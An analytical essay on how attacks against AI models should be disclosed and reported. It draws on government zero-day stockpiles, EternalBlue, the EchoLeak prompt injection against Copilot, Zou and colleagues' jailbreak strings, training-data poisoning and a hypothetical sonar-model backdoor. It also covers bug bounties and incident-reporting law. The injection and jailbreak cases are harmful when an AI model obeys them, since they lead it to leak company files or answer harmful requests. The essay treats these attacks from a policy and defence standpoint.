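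AI may be making disclosure riskier. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 (10.6 a month) and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (17.6 a month). Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so about four of the seven extra flaws each month were already public when attacked. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to study fixes and published attack code. Garrity's figures are less alarming. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as before, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

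### Flaws that governments keep secret

A government that discovers a software flaw can tell the software's maker or keep it secret for its own hackers to use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examines how long such secrets last. It uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, supplied by a group it doesn't identify. The exploits survived an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection.

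Supporters of stockpiling can argue that telling the maker protects very few people, because nobody else is likely to find a particular flaw soon. But a government seldom keeps only one. If it holds 50, and each has an independent 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery in a year, the chance that somebody finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be untypical, and that the study measures only how often secret flaws become public. Critics of stockpiling worry more about a rival intelligence service that finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet, and nobody can measure that from public records.

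Someone can also steal the secret. The NSA built EternalBlue to break into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files and, according to The Washington Post, used it for more than five years. After a theft put the tool at risk, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers, the group that also leaked the NSA file mentioning fast16, published EternalBlue a month later. Criminals soon used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so the tool had reached a rival state as well as criminals.

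Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days by then. A similar attack would probably still succeed, because organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the credit-rating company Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

A government that collects attacks on AI models could lose them in the same way. The danger to everyone else would depend on how many systems the attacks worked on. Text that hijacks most shopping agents would be as useful to a gang as EternalBlue was, but a backdoor in one navy's sonar model would help only someone trying to hide a submarine from that navy.

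Secret methods can spread through sales too. TechInformed reports that Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Among those it could attribute, Google for the first time linked more to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. If similar companies start selling attacks on models, a government won't need its own experts to carry one out.

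### What is different about models

Some weaknesses in machine-learning systems are ordinary software flaws. Google counted 2,076 in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026 and could confirm attacks on only a handful. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026 alone. He describes attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, in which intruders stole login details and mined cryptocurrency. Neither the theft nor the mining counts as an attack on a machine-learning system, though an intruder with that much access might also have been able to change what the agents did.

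Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to fix. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. A software company can usually correct the faulty code once it learns of a flaw, but in many cases a model's developer can only make the attack less likely to succeed.

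In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly released models to calculate strings of odd characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on hosted chatbots, including ChatGPT. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. A company can easily block a string it has seen, but anyone with the published method and a downloaded model can calculate another.

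The provider of a hosted model can protect every customer at once, though not always quickly. In January 2025 the security company Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a way of hiding instructions in an email so that Microsoft's Copilot assistant would leak data from a company's files. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had to do nothing, but it didn't finish until May. Aim published the details in June, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

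Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make users install it, and may not know who they are. Disclosing a weakness in such a model could leave old copies exposed for as long as anyone uses them.

### When to publish

People who favour full publication think that companies fix flaws faster under public pressure. They accept that attacks will increase and, as Bilge and Dumitras note, count on the increase to create that pressure. The evidence on whether the public gains overall is mixed. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that found disclosure improves security and another, using less data, that couldn't find equally strong evidence. With AI agents, full publication has a further advantage, because a business that learns of an unfixed weakness can stop its agent from using the bank account.

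The main reply is that attackers read the same publication. Pressure also can't produce a complete fix if none exists, although it may produce spending limits and other safeguards. In the break-even calculation, publishing a working attack saves a gang most of its development costs. But this hasn't always been enough to attract attackers. Carlini and colleagues published a cheap method of poisoning web data in 2023, and no real attack using it is publicly known. Google's scan also found little use of the stronger prompt injections that researchers published in 2025. Attackers either see too little profit in these methods or are waiting to use them.

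Delaying publication, often for 90 days, gives the maker time to prepare a fix but still sets a deadline. This suits hosted models best, since a fix can protect all customers before the details come out. For models whose weights have been released, a researcher could announce the weakness but hold back the working attack, though a skilled attacker might reconstruct the attack from the announcement.

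Anyone who has already found the weakness can keep using it during the delay. AI is also finding flaws faster than people can process them. Garrity reports that Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI, but he could trace only 126 to published CVE records. By his count, more than 150 had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without being published. Some findings may be duplicates or harmless, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws. Even so, a backlog that long makes any fixed delay hard to keep to.

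Reporting a flaw only to the software's maker gives attackers nothing. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes criminals who planned to use a flaw in a popular administration tool against many victims. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. The criminals had also made mistakes that probably interfered with their plan, so the warning may not be the only thing that disrupted it.

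Private warnings are easy to ignore. Only six of the ten dataset maintainers that Carlini and colleagues contacted adopted the recommended check. Private warnings also don't reach other companies with the same weakness, which matters more for models than for most software because Zou and colleagues' attack strings worked on models from different developers. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that large cloud providers routinely fix flaws found by AI without creating a public record, so outsiders can't study what went wrong.

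A short delay followed by publication seems the best of these choices for hosted models, because the provider can fix the flaw before attackers read about it. The case for delay is weaker where there is no fix to wait for.

AI companies already pay for some private reports of weaknesses through bug bounties. A programme Google announced in October 2025 offers up to $30,000 and covers hidden instructions that make its AI products take harmful actions, such as unlocking somebody's door. It doesn't pay people for getting a chatbot to say something forbidden, and asks them to report those cases through the feedback button instead. Anthropic has run separate programmes for that, offering up to $25,000 for a method that defeats its safeguards across many subjects. Someone who finds a problem may therefore have to work out whether it counts as a security flaw or as bad behaviour before knowing where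 to report it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every company it might affect. The central body would address the main failing of private reports, which is that they may not reach every affected company. But it would also hold working attacks on many companies' models, and that collection would be as attractive to thieves as the NSA's tools were.

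### Reporting attacks that have happened

A company can report an attack without explaining how to repeat it, so incident reporting should give attackers less help than disclosure does. But reporting comes too late to prevent the first attack.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies of their use. Some of the cases are real attacks, but many are researchers' demonstrations. Since 2024, MITRE has also let organisations share incidents confidentially, with the victim's name removed. ATLAS is useful for learning how an attack works, but the number of cases doesn't measure how often attacks happen. The AI Incident Database covers a wider range of incidents but relies heavily on press coverage, so it is best at capturing those in which somebody suffered an obvious harm and complained.

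The legal duties are newer. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also contains a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

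Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Tampering with a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

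The table applies these arrangements to two invented attacks from earlier sections.

| Where a report might appear | Gang makes shopping agents buy gift cards | State plants a backdoor in a navy's sonar model |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Probably, once somebody publishes an account of the method | Only after somebody exposes it |
| AI Incident Database | Probably, once victims complain and journalists write about it | Only after somebody exposes it |
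| EU AI Act | Perhaps, if the losses count as serious harm to property | No, because the Act excludes military systems |
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody is hurt and the losses are too small | Almost certainly not, because a sonar model is too small to qualify |

Even a perfect law would miss a secret attack, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. The public also won't learn of every attack that companies report. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary once a year.

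Companies may also be unsure whether they have suffered a crime. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) say that American computer-crime law plausibly covers some poisoning and evasion, since a prosecutor could argue that the attacker sent in code that damaged the system. That argument is harder to make about a system like Tay, which Microsoft designed to learn from whatever people told it. A company that can't tell abuse from ordinary use has little reason to call the police.

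### Why silence says so little

Even in ordinary computing, investigators detect low-effort, noisy attacks sooner than careful ones. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they found the intruder, they had no record of how it got in.

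Investigators in those cases at least had malware to find. A corrupted model may leave only wrong answers, which every model sometimes gives. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers weren't building machine-learning systems to support later investigation, and recommended better logs and alarms. Logs would help to trace someone who swapped a model file, but much less if the poisoned data had arrived years earlier in a contractor's labelled recordings that all looked like normal work.

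The delay before discovery could be very long. About 21 years passed between the creation of fast16 and its public identification, while Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed came to light after about a year. As an illustration, if a state corrupted a model in 2025, the public would learn of it around 2046 after a delay like fast16's, or around 2026 after one like Stuxnet's. Nobody can calculate a typical delay from such cases, because undiscovered attacks are missing from the average.

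A short calculation shows how much the lack of known cases should change anyone's opinion. Let a be the chance, before looking at the public record, that a certain kind of attack has happened. Let d be the chance that the public would know about it by now if it had. If the record is empty, the chance that the attack has happened becomes

a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

Suppose the initial chance that an attack has happened, a, is 20 percent for both a mass attack on AI agents and a secret attack on one military model. The mass attack would leave thousands of victims, so the chance that it would be on record, d, might be 90 percent. An empty record would then lower the chance that it has happened from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If d is only 5 percent for the secret attack, an empty record lowers the chance only to about 19 percent. These inputs are guesses, but any reasonable choice gives a large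 difference between the two results.

The formula never gives an answer higher than *a*, so an empty record can't be evidence that a secret attack has happened, even if a skilful attacker would leave one. Anyone who thinks that states have already corrupted military models needs other evidence, such as a defector's account, a leaked document or a tampered file. An unexplained error is weak evidence because ordinary models produce so many.

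Discovery also depends on whether anyone keeps the evidence. Researchers could analyse fast16 two decades later because somebody had uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning site. Organisations rarely have a reason to upload an old model to such a site, and many will delete the weights and training data when they install a replacement. If the navy does that with its sonar model, researchers may have nothing to examine in 2046.
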